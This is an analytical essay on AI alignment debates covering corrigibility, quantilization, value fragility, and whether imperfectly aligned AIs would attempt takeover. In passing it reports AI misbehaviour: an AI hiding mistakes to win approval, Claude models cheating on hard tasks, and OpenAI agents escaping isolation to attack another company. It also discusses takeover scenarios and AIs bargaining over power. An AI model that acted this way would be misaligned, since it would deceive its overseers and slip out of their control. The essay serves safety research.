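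For this to work, the AI has to recognize when it is misleading people or getting in their way, which Christiano thinks is fairly easy. An AI doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, and judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the plan. He also expects AIs to get better at such predictions as they become more capable.

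The AI's willingness to accept correction also can't depend on sharing people's long-term values. Christiano warns that if it cooperates only because it expects cooperation to serve those values, a slight difference in values could turn it into an adversary. The basin therefore helps an AI that cares about what people want now, including their wish to be able to correct it, but not one that has nearly human values and pursues them directly.

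Christiano admits that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin, but hopes developers can design AIs in which such changes are unlikely. He calls his argument "not at all formal" and says that corrigibility learned in training can't protect against failures of the learning itself. By his account, Yudkowsky worries that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle it examines. Nobody can test this yet on an AI that is smarter than people at everything.

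It may also be hard to tell whether an AI is in the basin. An AI that wants its overseer's approval will accept most of the same corrections as one that wants its overseer to be well informed. But when the first AI could win approval by hiding a mistake, it has a reason to do so. People would then think they were correcting the AI when they were actually training it to hide its errors better.

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, instead of combining it with another goal such as curing cancer. Wilbin, summarizing an interview with Harms, describes this as a high-risk strategy that could improve humanity's chances if developers insist on going ahead. The reader who objected to Carlsmith's restraints prefers this approach because the AI would plan to keep people in control. Harms later accepted, because of the idea of a basin, that an imperfectly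 aligned AI might pass up a chance to disempower people.

### Picking a good option instead of the best

Developers could also limit how hard an AI searches. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor for an AI called a quantilizer, which chooses like this:

1. Start with a distribution of ordinary actions, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
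2. Rank the actions by the learned goal.
3. Keep the top fraction *q*, such as the top 10 percent.
4. Pick one of those at random, according to how common it was in the original distribution.

No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among ordinary actions, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the average harm from ordinary actions, however wrong the learned goal is. The limit is 10 times for *q* = 10 percent and 100 times for *q* = 1 percent.

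Take the earlier one-in-a-million option, which is worth 0 and has a learned score of 1.5. Suppose the AI scores every other option correctly, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average error is then 0.0000015. With *q* = 1 percent, the expected error on the chosen option is at most 100 times that, or 0.00015. The table shows what happens as *q* shrinks:

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Chance of the bad option | Average value |
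|---|---|---|
| Everything (imitation) | 1 in a million | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9985 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 in a million | Certain | 0 |

Even mild selection gives most of the benefit here, and the AI becomes dangerous only when it gets close to maximizing. But if the bad option is the end of humanity rather than a wasted choice, a chance of 1 in 100,000 per decision is far too high. The method also can't get much out of actions people almost never take. If a cure for some disease requires a plan people would think of once in a billion tries, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the ordinary harm.

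MIRI warns that quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and the AI chooses each step with *q* = 10 percent. Each step can become 10 times as likely, so the whole plan can become 10 billion times as likely. A plan that people would carry out by chance once in a trillion tries could then happen once in 100 tries. The AI could avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans, but it would need a good model of the complete plans people make.

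*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the guarantee weakens as the possible hidden benefits of actions grow, and disappears if those benefits have no limit. In that case only pure imitation has a guarantee. To see why hidden benefits matter, suppose nine out of ten ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the tenth has a hidden harm of 9. The hidden effects average zero, so ordinary behavior looks harmless. But if the harmful tenth has the highest learned scores, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10 percent will pick only harmful actions and lose 9 every time.

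Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, giving the AIs a misleading score to pursue. Ordinary optimizers exploited the score. For example, a simulated walker rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing. Quantilizers did better than the optimizers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better with the walker but somewhat worse in the other two games. Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave any guarantee. These results suggest that mild optimization can prevent some failures, but they don't show that it would be useful in a powerful AI. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

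### The speed of correction

A guarantee for a single choice matters less if people can repair the damage and improve the AI before it chooses again, as Grace argues in her reply to *Value is Fragile*. If an AI suddenly takes over the world, its errors may last forever. But if AIs gradually become a large part of how the world works, and people can keep changing or replacing them, she thinks we should compare how fast people correct AIs with how fast AIs gain influence.

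Suppose AIs make 1 percent of important decisions today, and developers need two years to find and fix a serious flaw. If that share doubles every year, it will reach half in a little under six years, which leaves time for two full rounds of correction. If it doubles every three months, it will reach half in about 17 months, before developers have finished fixing the same flaw.

Grace adds that people already live with powerful things that don't quite share their values, such as corporations and political movements, and that laws and social pressure continually restrain these. She doesn't think imperfect AIs would obviously be worse. The comparison is fair while AIs remain about as powerful as the institutions that oversee them. Laws restrain companies partly because no company is stronger than everyone else combined, but a superintelligence might be.

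Correction also takes longer if nobody notices the problem, or if someone profits from it. A chatbot's flattery may please customers for a long time before anyone documents the harm, and a strategically deceptive AI would try to look as if it needed no correction. Grace calls these empirical questions about how large different effects are, and says she hasn't seen much analysis of them.

### Pressure to build maximizers

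Pessimists can reply that restrained AIs won't stay restrained, because people will want AIs that pursue real-world outcomes persistently over long periods, and power is useful for almost any such outcome. Carlsmith takes a version of this argument more seriously than any other reason to expect AIs with long-term goals. A rule against breaking the law also makes it harder for an AI to earn money, at least when it could break the law without getting caught. A company that relaxes its AI's restraints might therefore gain an advantage over one that doesn't.

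Carlsmith answers that companies need AIs that can plan over years, not AIs that care about the whole future of the universe. He thinks AIs with short-term goals could do a lot of valuable work, including monitoring other AIs and helping with alignment research. An AI that pursues a long-term outcome because someone told it to could also stop when told to, and customers have good reasons to want that. But a reader pointed out that this doesn't stop others from building a less restrained AI. A cautious developer could even build a long-term optimizer first because they fear such a rival.

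Companies have been selling increasingly independent AIs for some time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* predicts that developers will train models to act in the world because they are selling them as programming assistants and remote workers. By 2026, OpenAI was inviting customers to rely on GPT-6 Astra's judgment. The Claude models that Greenblatt gave long assignments often cheated on the hardest ones, where a person would also have had the most trouble correcting them.

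The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident were apparently trying to get a good benchmark score, which supports Carlsmith's view that agents can work independently without goals about the distant future. But they didn't need such goals to escape their isolation and attack another company.

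## Two debates in which the speakers used different measures

People who argue about approximate alignment often don't state how hard the AI will pursue its goal, which options it can reach, or whether people can still correct it. This happened in two long public exchanges, one about Grace's 2019 reply to *Value is Fragile* and the other about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Most participants were AI risk researchers, but they still misread each other.

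### How far is "a little bit wrong"?

Grace was answering the claim that if people get their description of a good future "even a little bit wrong", most futures that fit the description will be worthless. She objected that the standard examples leave out a whole value, and that they assume an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever.

In the most popular comment on her essay, Wentworth pointed out that "a little bit" had no fixed meaning, because nobody had said how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Two things that an AI represents as nearly the same might seem very different to people. For example, an AI that judges parties by the guests' faces and voices might represent a real party as nearly the same as one where all the guests are paid actors. Wentworth accepted that value may not be fragile if people measure distance with their own concepts. But he was sure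 that it is fragile under many mathematically simple distances, and he thought nobody knew which distance was relevant or how to write it down.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that machine learning "seems really good at learning good distance metrics". Simple handwritten rules for recognizing pictures or speech would be fragile too, yet trained networks recognize both well. If machine learning can also learn the right distance, developers don't need to write it down.

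Shah and Wentworth meant different things by a good distance measure. Shah meant one that lets a system do its task well, which is a measure of behavioral closeness. Wentworth was describing conceptual closeness, so he wanted a measure that matches people's judgments of which things are alike. He thought a network could become superb at predicting hidden pixels while grouping scenes in ways no person would.

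Shah then asked why values should be any different from pictures. He guessed that Wentworth was imagining an AI that optimizes hard for its learned idea of value. Shah accepted that if developers froze that idea and then made the AI much more capable, things were "reasonably likely to go badly". But he expected AIs to keep learning about values as they became more capable. He wasn't certain of disaster even if the idea was frozen, since Wentworth presumably didn't share all of Shah's values, and a more capable Wentworth wouldn't obviously be disastrous for Shah.

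Wentworth answered that his point was about whether the network would have human concepts in the first place, not about optimization. He doubted that it would, and he asked how anyone could check.

### Predicting and verifying

Shah predicted that vision models would come to have roughly the human concept of a tree, though perhaps not of a Christmas tree, if they also learned from touch, sound, and the results of their own actions in the world. He added, "I'm not claiming we can verify it."

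Wentworth wrote that this might be the crux. He agreed with the prediction about trees, though he didn't expect it to extend to values. But he considered a safety claim that nobody can verify "completely useless for AI safety".

Shah and Wentworth could both be right about the same AI. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that its concept of human welfare is good enough to rely on, and nobody has a way to test it. Shah could predict that the AI will probably be safe, while Wentworth could say that nobody knows it is safe and that a developer who releases it accepts a 10 percent chance of disaster. The two questions are still connected, because a reliable test would let developers reject bad concepts, which would make a good outcome more likely.

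Another commenter objected that safety research exists to save the world, and that a saved world is just as good if nobody verified anything beforehand. Wentworth answered with the example of an engineer designing the world's largest bridge. An assistant reports that millions of earlier bridges stayed up, so a larger version of a standard design probably will too. Wentworth would find this comforting but wouldn't build until he had run simulations, because a record-breaking bridge might fail in ways ordinary bridges don't. He said he would accept reasoning from strong enough prior knowledge and wasn't asking for a proof of everything.

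The bridge example is a good argument against relying on a trend when the new case differs from all the old ones. But engineers have accurate simulations of bridges, and nobody has anything comparable for a superintelligence. Wentworth's standard therefore supports not building one yet, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a superintelligence is to go wrong if someone builds it anyway.

Shah was frustrated that another long exchange had ended in a disagreement he already knew about. He asked whether Wentworth was predicting after all that AIs will almost certainly cause a catastrophe if people can't verify them, and, if so, why. Wentworth gave no reasons. He said he had taken Grace to be asking in her essay why safety researchers care about fragility, more than whether value is fragile.

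Shah also said he doesn't want anyone to build an AI that guesses human values and optimizes them. He would prefer one that tries to help, the way a personal assistant can help you without knowing exactly what you value. So he had been defending learned values partly for the sake of argument. Wentworth doubted that such an AI would avoid the problem, because it would still need concepts like "wanting something", which he considers much harder to pin down than "tree".

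Participants also compared outcomes with different baselines. Grace compared imperfect AI with today's companies and political movements, while one commenter worried more about wasting what might be humanity's last good chance to get alignment right. Even if an AI compared well with those companies and movements, building it could still waste that chance.

### Fragile to which changes?

About a year later, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, reviewed the essay and its comments. He found each comment well thought out but said many people were "secretly arguing for and against different propositions".

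Turner calls value fragility a measure of how sensitive the value of the final outcome is to a particular change in the starting conditions. This sensitivity depends on what happens in between, which he calls the dynamics. For example, a maximizer and a quantilizer with the same flawed goal would produce different futures. The dynamics also include the rest of society. Turner suggests that recommender systems would have weakened people's control over their attention less in a society that already managed machine learning well.

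Two people could therefore agree exactly on how far an AI's values are from ours and still disagree about fragility. Someone who expects a maximizer to take over quickly will say that value is fragile. Someone who expects many limited AIs, with incentives that stop anything from going too wrong, will say that it isn't. Turner would rather ask:

- For a given way of optimizing, which errors in a goal ruin the outcome?
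- For a given set of errors, which kinds of systems still produce good outcomes?
- Which kinds of systems will people actually build?

He also thinks Grace's summary left out a step. Yudkowsky's stated thesis is that the future will be worthless unless a goal system with a detailed inheritance from human morals shapes it. That statement doesn't mention anyone writing a description of those morals and giving it to a maximizer. Turner accepts that something has to steer the future toward what people value, because no single way of acting is good for every goal.

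Suppose, for example, that an AI must choose between *A* and *B*, and it knows that one is worth 1 and the other 0 but has no idea which. If it picks *A* with probability *p*, it gets *p* on average when *A* is the good one and 1 − *p* when *B* is. At least one of these averages is at most 1/2, so the AI can't guarantee more than half the available value. Turner proved a more general version of this.

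He is right about the thesis sentence. But Yudkowsky's essay also argues that an AI with every human value except boredom would ruin the future. That is a claim about errors in a goal, so Grace was answering something Yudkowsky had said.

Wentworth read the start of Turner's review and thought it was right, except that it should have treated the question of how to measure distance separately. He had forgotten making the same point a year earlier, in a passage Turner quoted. He proposed asking "under what distance metric(s)" human values are fragile, rather than whether they are fragile. Someone could study that question once and reuse the answer for many scenarios. If one AI takes over suddenly, the relevant distance probably depends on which things that AI considers similar. If AI-run companies compete, it may depend on profit. Two ways of running a factory would then count as close if they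 earned the same profit, even if one poisoned a river.

Turner objected that the dynamics still matter, and the two of them worked out a common version:

1. Find the world that scores highest on the intended goal, among those the AI can reach.
2. Change the goal in some specified way, and find the reachable world that scores highest on the changed goal.
3. Compare how good the two worlds are by the intended goal.

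Wentworth wanted to represent the dynamics by the limits on which worlds are reachable. He illustrated this with a formula for how value declines with small departures from the best world. In an invented example, an AI sets a room's temperature and the shade of its walls. If the temperature is *t* steps from the ideal and the shade is *s* steps from the ideal, the room's value is 100 − 100*t*² − *s*².

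| The AI's favorite setting | Value if it controls both | Value if it can't change the ideal temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Shade half a step off | 99.75 | 99.75 |
| Temperature half a step off | 75 | 100 |

Both AIs aim for a room half a step from the ideal one, but the error in temperature reduces the room's value by 100 times as much as the error in shade. Value in this room is thus fragile to the temperature error and robust to the shade error. But the temperature error does no harm if the AI can't change the temperature, so which AI is worse depends on what the AIs can change.

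Wentworth said the formula has "a very long list of problems". One is that it works only near the best world, whereas pessimists mostly worry about worlds very far from it. His version also assumes that the AI chooses the highest-scoring world it can reach. A quantilizer with the same goal and options could choose differently, so we need to know how hard the AI searches as well as what it can reach.

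Turner agreed that the common version was basically what he had meant, but wasn't sure anyone would find good theorems about it. Skalse and colleagues later provided some with their STARC metrics, for environments that researchers can specify. The table shows how many different things people had been discussing.

| Statement | What it compares | On which inputs | How much optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
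| Yudkowsky: without a detailed inheritance from human morals, the future is worthless | The resulting future and a good one | Everything that could happen | Enough to shape the whole future |
| Grace: learned values may be close enough | The AI's values and ours, by how good the results are | Typical cases, then a world that AIs gradually influence | Limited, since people keep correcting the AIs |
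| Wentworth in 2019: distance isn't defined in advance | What people and an AI consider similar | Not stated | Not stated |
| Shah: machine learning can learn the distance | How well a system does its task, then whether it shares human concepts | Those that rich training data covers | Not much on a frozen concept, since the AI keeps learning |
| Turner: fragility depends on the dynamics | The outcomes before and after a change | Whatever the scenario includes | Any amount, as long as the speaker states it |
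| Wentworth after the review: ask which distances make values fragile | The best worlds under two goals | All reachable worlds | As much as possible |

Shah and Wentworth changed measures during the argument, but they noticed and told each other. They were left with a factual disagreement about whether AIs will learn human concepts of value as readily as they learn about trees.

### Imperfect alignment and catastrophic misalignment

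In 2025, Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a post on Twitter. He distinguished imperfectly aligned AIs, which sometimes fail to do what people want, from catastrophically misaligned AIs, which would try to take power from humanity if they had the opportunity. MacAskill thinks there is plenty of evidence that AIs will be imperfectly aligned, but not much that they will try to take over.

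His distinction concerns what an AI does when it has a chance to seize power, rather than how far its goal is from the intended one. One AI might flatter users and cheat on a quarter of its tasks yet refuse every such chance, while another might behave perfectly until it gets one. Some behavior, such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, falls between cheating on tasks and seizing power.

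MacAskill also rejects arguments about what most possible goals are like. He says that most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but this doesn't tell you much about his chance of hitting it if he aims. Harms agrees that the number of bad goals proves little by itself. He says the pessimists' argument also needs the claim that developers' "optimization pressure towards aligned goals is weak". Counting possible goals can't show whether that claim is true, because it depends on facts about training.

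### New options instead of literal imperfection

Bensinger replied that he and his colleagues don't expect disaster just because alignment is "literally imperfect". He thinks the main problem is that AIs "find new and better options over time". He expects a superintelligence's goals to be a mess of partly conflicting drives that led to nice results only while its options were limited.

He quotes a private comment in which Yudkowsky says the 2025 book doesn't rely much on the old fragility thesis. Yudkowsky doesn't expect current methods to produce an AI that cares about love, life and happiness but not music. He expects that developers will get parts of the goal "sorta right on the training distribution", but that the outcome the AI would most prefer will be nowhere near what they hoped for.

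So Yudkowsky's main claim in 2025 differs from the one Grace answered. In 2009 he argued that a goal missing a single human value could ruin the future. In 2025 he argues that training won't produce a goal even that close to human values, although tests on familiar inputs may make it look as if it had. Someone could reject the first claim, as Grace does, and still accept the second.

Bensinger explicitly measures alignment by comparing the world an AI would most prefer, out of all the options a superintelligence might discover, with a world that is good for people. MacAskill's evidence comes mostly from how today's AIs behave, so to answer Bensinger he needs a reason to expect that behavior to carry over to a superintelligence.

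MacAskill does offer a reason. He thinks the book skips the most important period, when AIs go from roughly human abilities to much greater ones. People could align or control an AI a little weaker than themselves, then use it to help with the next one, and so on. They would have a lot of AI labor for alignment research and learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like.

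Bensinger answers with the example of a general whose army grows by one soldier a day. The slow growth doesn't make the general safe, because he will eventually be able to stage a coup. Tests from before that day aren't reliable evidence of what he will do afterwards. Even if his superiors could read his mind and trained him to stop wondering whether a coup would succeed, the training would have to keep working once a coup could succeed. Bensinger adds that the disaster scenario in the book also involves fairly gradual progress.

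The example of the general shows that slow progress doesn't remove the first dangerous opportunity, but slow progress can still help. If the army grows by a soldier a day, his superiors have years to watch him, replace him or appoint officers who would refuse to join a coup. How much this helps depends on how good the tests are and whether people act on the results. Harms also cites the book's point that people with a clever plan for getting several tries still get only one try at making that plan work.

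### Harms changes his mind

When Harms first read MacAskill's review, he thought the distinction between imperfect and catastrophic was a mistake. He believed that any imperfectly aligned AI powerful enough to have a real chance of disempowering people would cause a catastrophe. Then he thought of a counterexample from his own research on corrigibility.

An AI that is nearly corrigible and inside Christiano's basin of attraction is still imperfectly aligned, since a fully corrigible AI would be better at keeping people in control. But if it is close enough to fully corrigible, Harms thinks it probably wouldn't disempower people, at least not every time it had the chance. He concluded that the distinction is "indeed a vital one", said he was embarrassed to have missed it and apologized.

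This is an important concession because Harms works at MIRI and is generally pessimistic. The counterexample shows that great power combined with an imperfect goal doesn't guarantee catastrophe.

Harms still doubts that AI companies will produce an AI like this. He would want them to choose a simple goal that people understand well, train the AI in many environments, including some designed to trick it, and then test it in strange new ones. If it failed those tests, they would have to start from scratch. He offered to bet that the first company to build human-level AI won't focus heavily on whether its good behavior carries over to new environments.

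A commenter who shares his low opinion of the companies was more optimistic, putting the chance of dying at 10 to 30 percent. The commenter thinks the basin is larger than people assume, because of natural properties of systems that act as agents. Both accept that a nearly corrigible AI might be safe, but they disagree on the factual question of how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

### A paperclip maximizer that prefers a salary

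MacAskill has another reason to think that an AI with the wrong goal might not try to take over. Suppose the first superintelligence values only paperclips but is risk-averse about resources, so it would rather have a fixed amount for sure than a 50 percent chance of twice as much. MacAskill thinks it would prefer a guaranteed salary to a gamble between ruling the world and being shut down.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* develops this idea into a proposal for companies to train AIs to value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the last, whatever the AIs ultimately want. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, MacAskill would also have people pay AIs for their work and build institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them.

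The deal can be cheap or ruinously expensive, depending on how likely a takeover is to succeed. Suppose an AI gets all the world's resources if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and it trusts people to keep their word. The table shows the share of resources that people must offer before cooperation looks at least as good to the AI as an attempt:

| How much the AI values a share of resources | Takeover has a 50% chance | Takeover has a 99% chance |
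|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 50% | 99% |
| As the square root of the share | 25% | 98% |
| As the tenth root of the share | 0.1% | 90% |

If the chance of success is 50 percent, a strongly risk-averse AI accepts one part in a thousand. If success is nearly certain, even a very risk-averse AI demands almost everything. If the AI thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people will break their promise, no offer in the last column is enough.

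Bensinger and Harms both objected that cooperating can be the riskier choice for an AI, because people might shut it down, replace it, or build another AI that takes everything. Harms imagined someone who thinks life today is perfect and can press one of two buttons. A cautious person would press the one that ensures nobody will spoil the world, rather than the one that means trusting people not to.

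A researcher who is writing a paper on the subject with MacAskill replied that taking over carries no risk in this example, whereas in a more realistic one the second button would have a 50 percent chance of killing whoever pressed it. He agreed that the proposal works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to receive its pay than to win a rebellion. He finds this plausible for moderately powerful AIs, which could do a lot of safety research before anyone builds an AI with better odds of winning. Harms had no objection in principle, but he doesn't assume that an AI will see trusting people as the safer choice.

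The example supports MacAskill's distinction by showing that an AI can be catastrophically wrong about what to value and still not try to seize power. Wanting only paperclips is about as far from the intended goal as a goal can be, whether measured by outcome or by concept. If this AI cooperates, it does so because of the odds and its attitude to risk, so its restraint is no evidence that approximate alignment is good enough.

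### What the comparison with evolution was for

MacAskill also criticized the book's comparison with evolution. As he summarizes it, the book infers that a superintelligence's goals will be as unpredictable as human desires were, and as far from what developers intended as those desires are from genetic fitness. He points out that developers, unlike evolution, will be trying to produce a mind that pursues the intended goals in new environments. He adds that they can test an AI in many situations, shape its mind in detail, look inside it and train away any general desire for power.

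Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, thinks this summary leaves out most of the argument. He reads the book like this:

1. The link between training and the preferences it produces is complicated, and nobody understands it well. The comparison with evolution supports this step, along with examples from current AIs.
2. Some of the complications are hard to notice, and some are hard to fix.
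3. Some appear only after an AI has thought and learned a great deal, corrected itself or built new AIs.
4. So developers can't realistically remove all the complications with anything like their present understanding.

The book says that if the complications all showed up early and had easy solutions, its warning would be only about what happens if "any fool" builds a superintelligence. Gillen thinks the differences MacAskill points out are real but don't affect the first step. In his view, they at most suggest that developers can notice and fix complications, which is relevant to the second step. He thinks the odd behavior of current models shows that the available methods don't do this well. He also thinks MacAskill ignored the third step completely.

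A critic replied that the book isn't nearly that precise about which part of AI development each claim covers, and that few readers would have understood it as Gillen did. Gillen admitted that he could make the book sound just as bad by picking at details. He also noted that the chapter gives only brief examples of complications that are hard to notice, and doesn't support the claim that some are hard to fix.

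Gillen is right that the comparison was never meant to prove the whole conclusion. But the differences MacAskill points out still matter, because the fourth step depends on how well developers can notice and fix problems. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with Claude partly support each side, since Anthropic noticed a serious problem, but the most obvious remedy mainly improved the test scores.

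Another commenter defended the comparison on the grounds that people went from having few options to having many, as a future superintelligence would. The commenter added that nobody can test in advance how someone would behave after such a change, because a person who was told he was now emperor of the galaxy, for example, wouldn't believe it.

| Statement | What it compares | On which inputs | How much optimization |
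|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill: imperfect isn't catastrophic | Ordinary failures and attempts to take power | Today's tasks, and later chances to take power | Increasing gradually, while people can still respond |
| Bensinger: new options are the problem | What the AI would most prefer and what is good for people | Options a superintelligence discovers | Very strong |
| Harms: a nearly corrigible AI may be safe | An AI's willingness to accept correction and the ideal willingness | Chances to disempower people | Possibly strong, as long as the AI still accepts correction |
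| MacAskill: a risk-averse AI may cooperate | The AI's expected gain from a salary and from a takeover | Takeover attempts that might fail | Strong, but averse to gambles |
| Gillen: some complications appear late | The preferences training produces and the intended ones | Situations after reflection, self-correction or building new AIs | Increasing as the AI develops |

### Whether anyone equivocated

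In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from imperfect alignment to takeover by adding claims about what happens when an AI becomes more capable and gets new options. Without those claims, they would be using "misaligned" in two senses. Critics can reasonably get the impression that they are, because the book's examples of AIs behaving strangely are mostly ordinary failures. Critics can say that the added claims lack support, but not that the book leaves them out.

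Harms held the view that MacAskill was attacking. Until he read the review, he thought that any powerful, imperfectly aligned AI would cause a catastrophe. His concession is good evidence that some people had been treating the two kinds of misalignment as one.

Bensinger's reply also skips a step. He writes that whatever developers do to make an AI's goals robust will "inevitably fail" to make them robust in every respect that matters. Even if that is true, it guarantees only that the goals will fail in at least one important respect, and a takeover requires a failure that affects whether the AI leaves people in control. An AI could have badly distorted ideas about art or friendship and still shut down when told to. Bensinger expects the failures to include the kind that leads to takeover, but that is a further prediction, and Harms's nearly corrigible AI would be an exception to it.

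Bensinger misunderstood MacAskill's position as well. MacAskill had called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger took this as something people might say about a 1 in 10,000 chance, and replied as if MacAskill thought the companies had alignment under control and wanted governments to let them race. Bensinger apologized after MacAskill answered that he puts the risk at 1 to 10 percent, finds the current situation crazy and wants the option of slowing AI down.

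Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks that when someone says things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, people at MIRI often mistake this for a claim that a plan guarantees it. Shah and Wentworth had the same misunderstanding in 2019, when Shah was making a prediction and Wentworth wanted something he could verify. Yudkowsky's stated standard is closer to Wentworth's. In a passage Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky asks for justified confidence that a useful AI will "not kill literally everyone".

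Some disagreement remained after these corrections. Bensinger's side holds that present alignment work is insufficient, though not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of that, given that future researchers may have AI help and extra time. One reader asked in return why anyone should be confident that such work will be enough. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the top of MacAskill's range, can't be confident either way. Bensinger writes that people who faced the same chance of a plane crash would stop their families from boarding.
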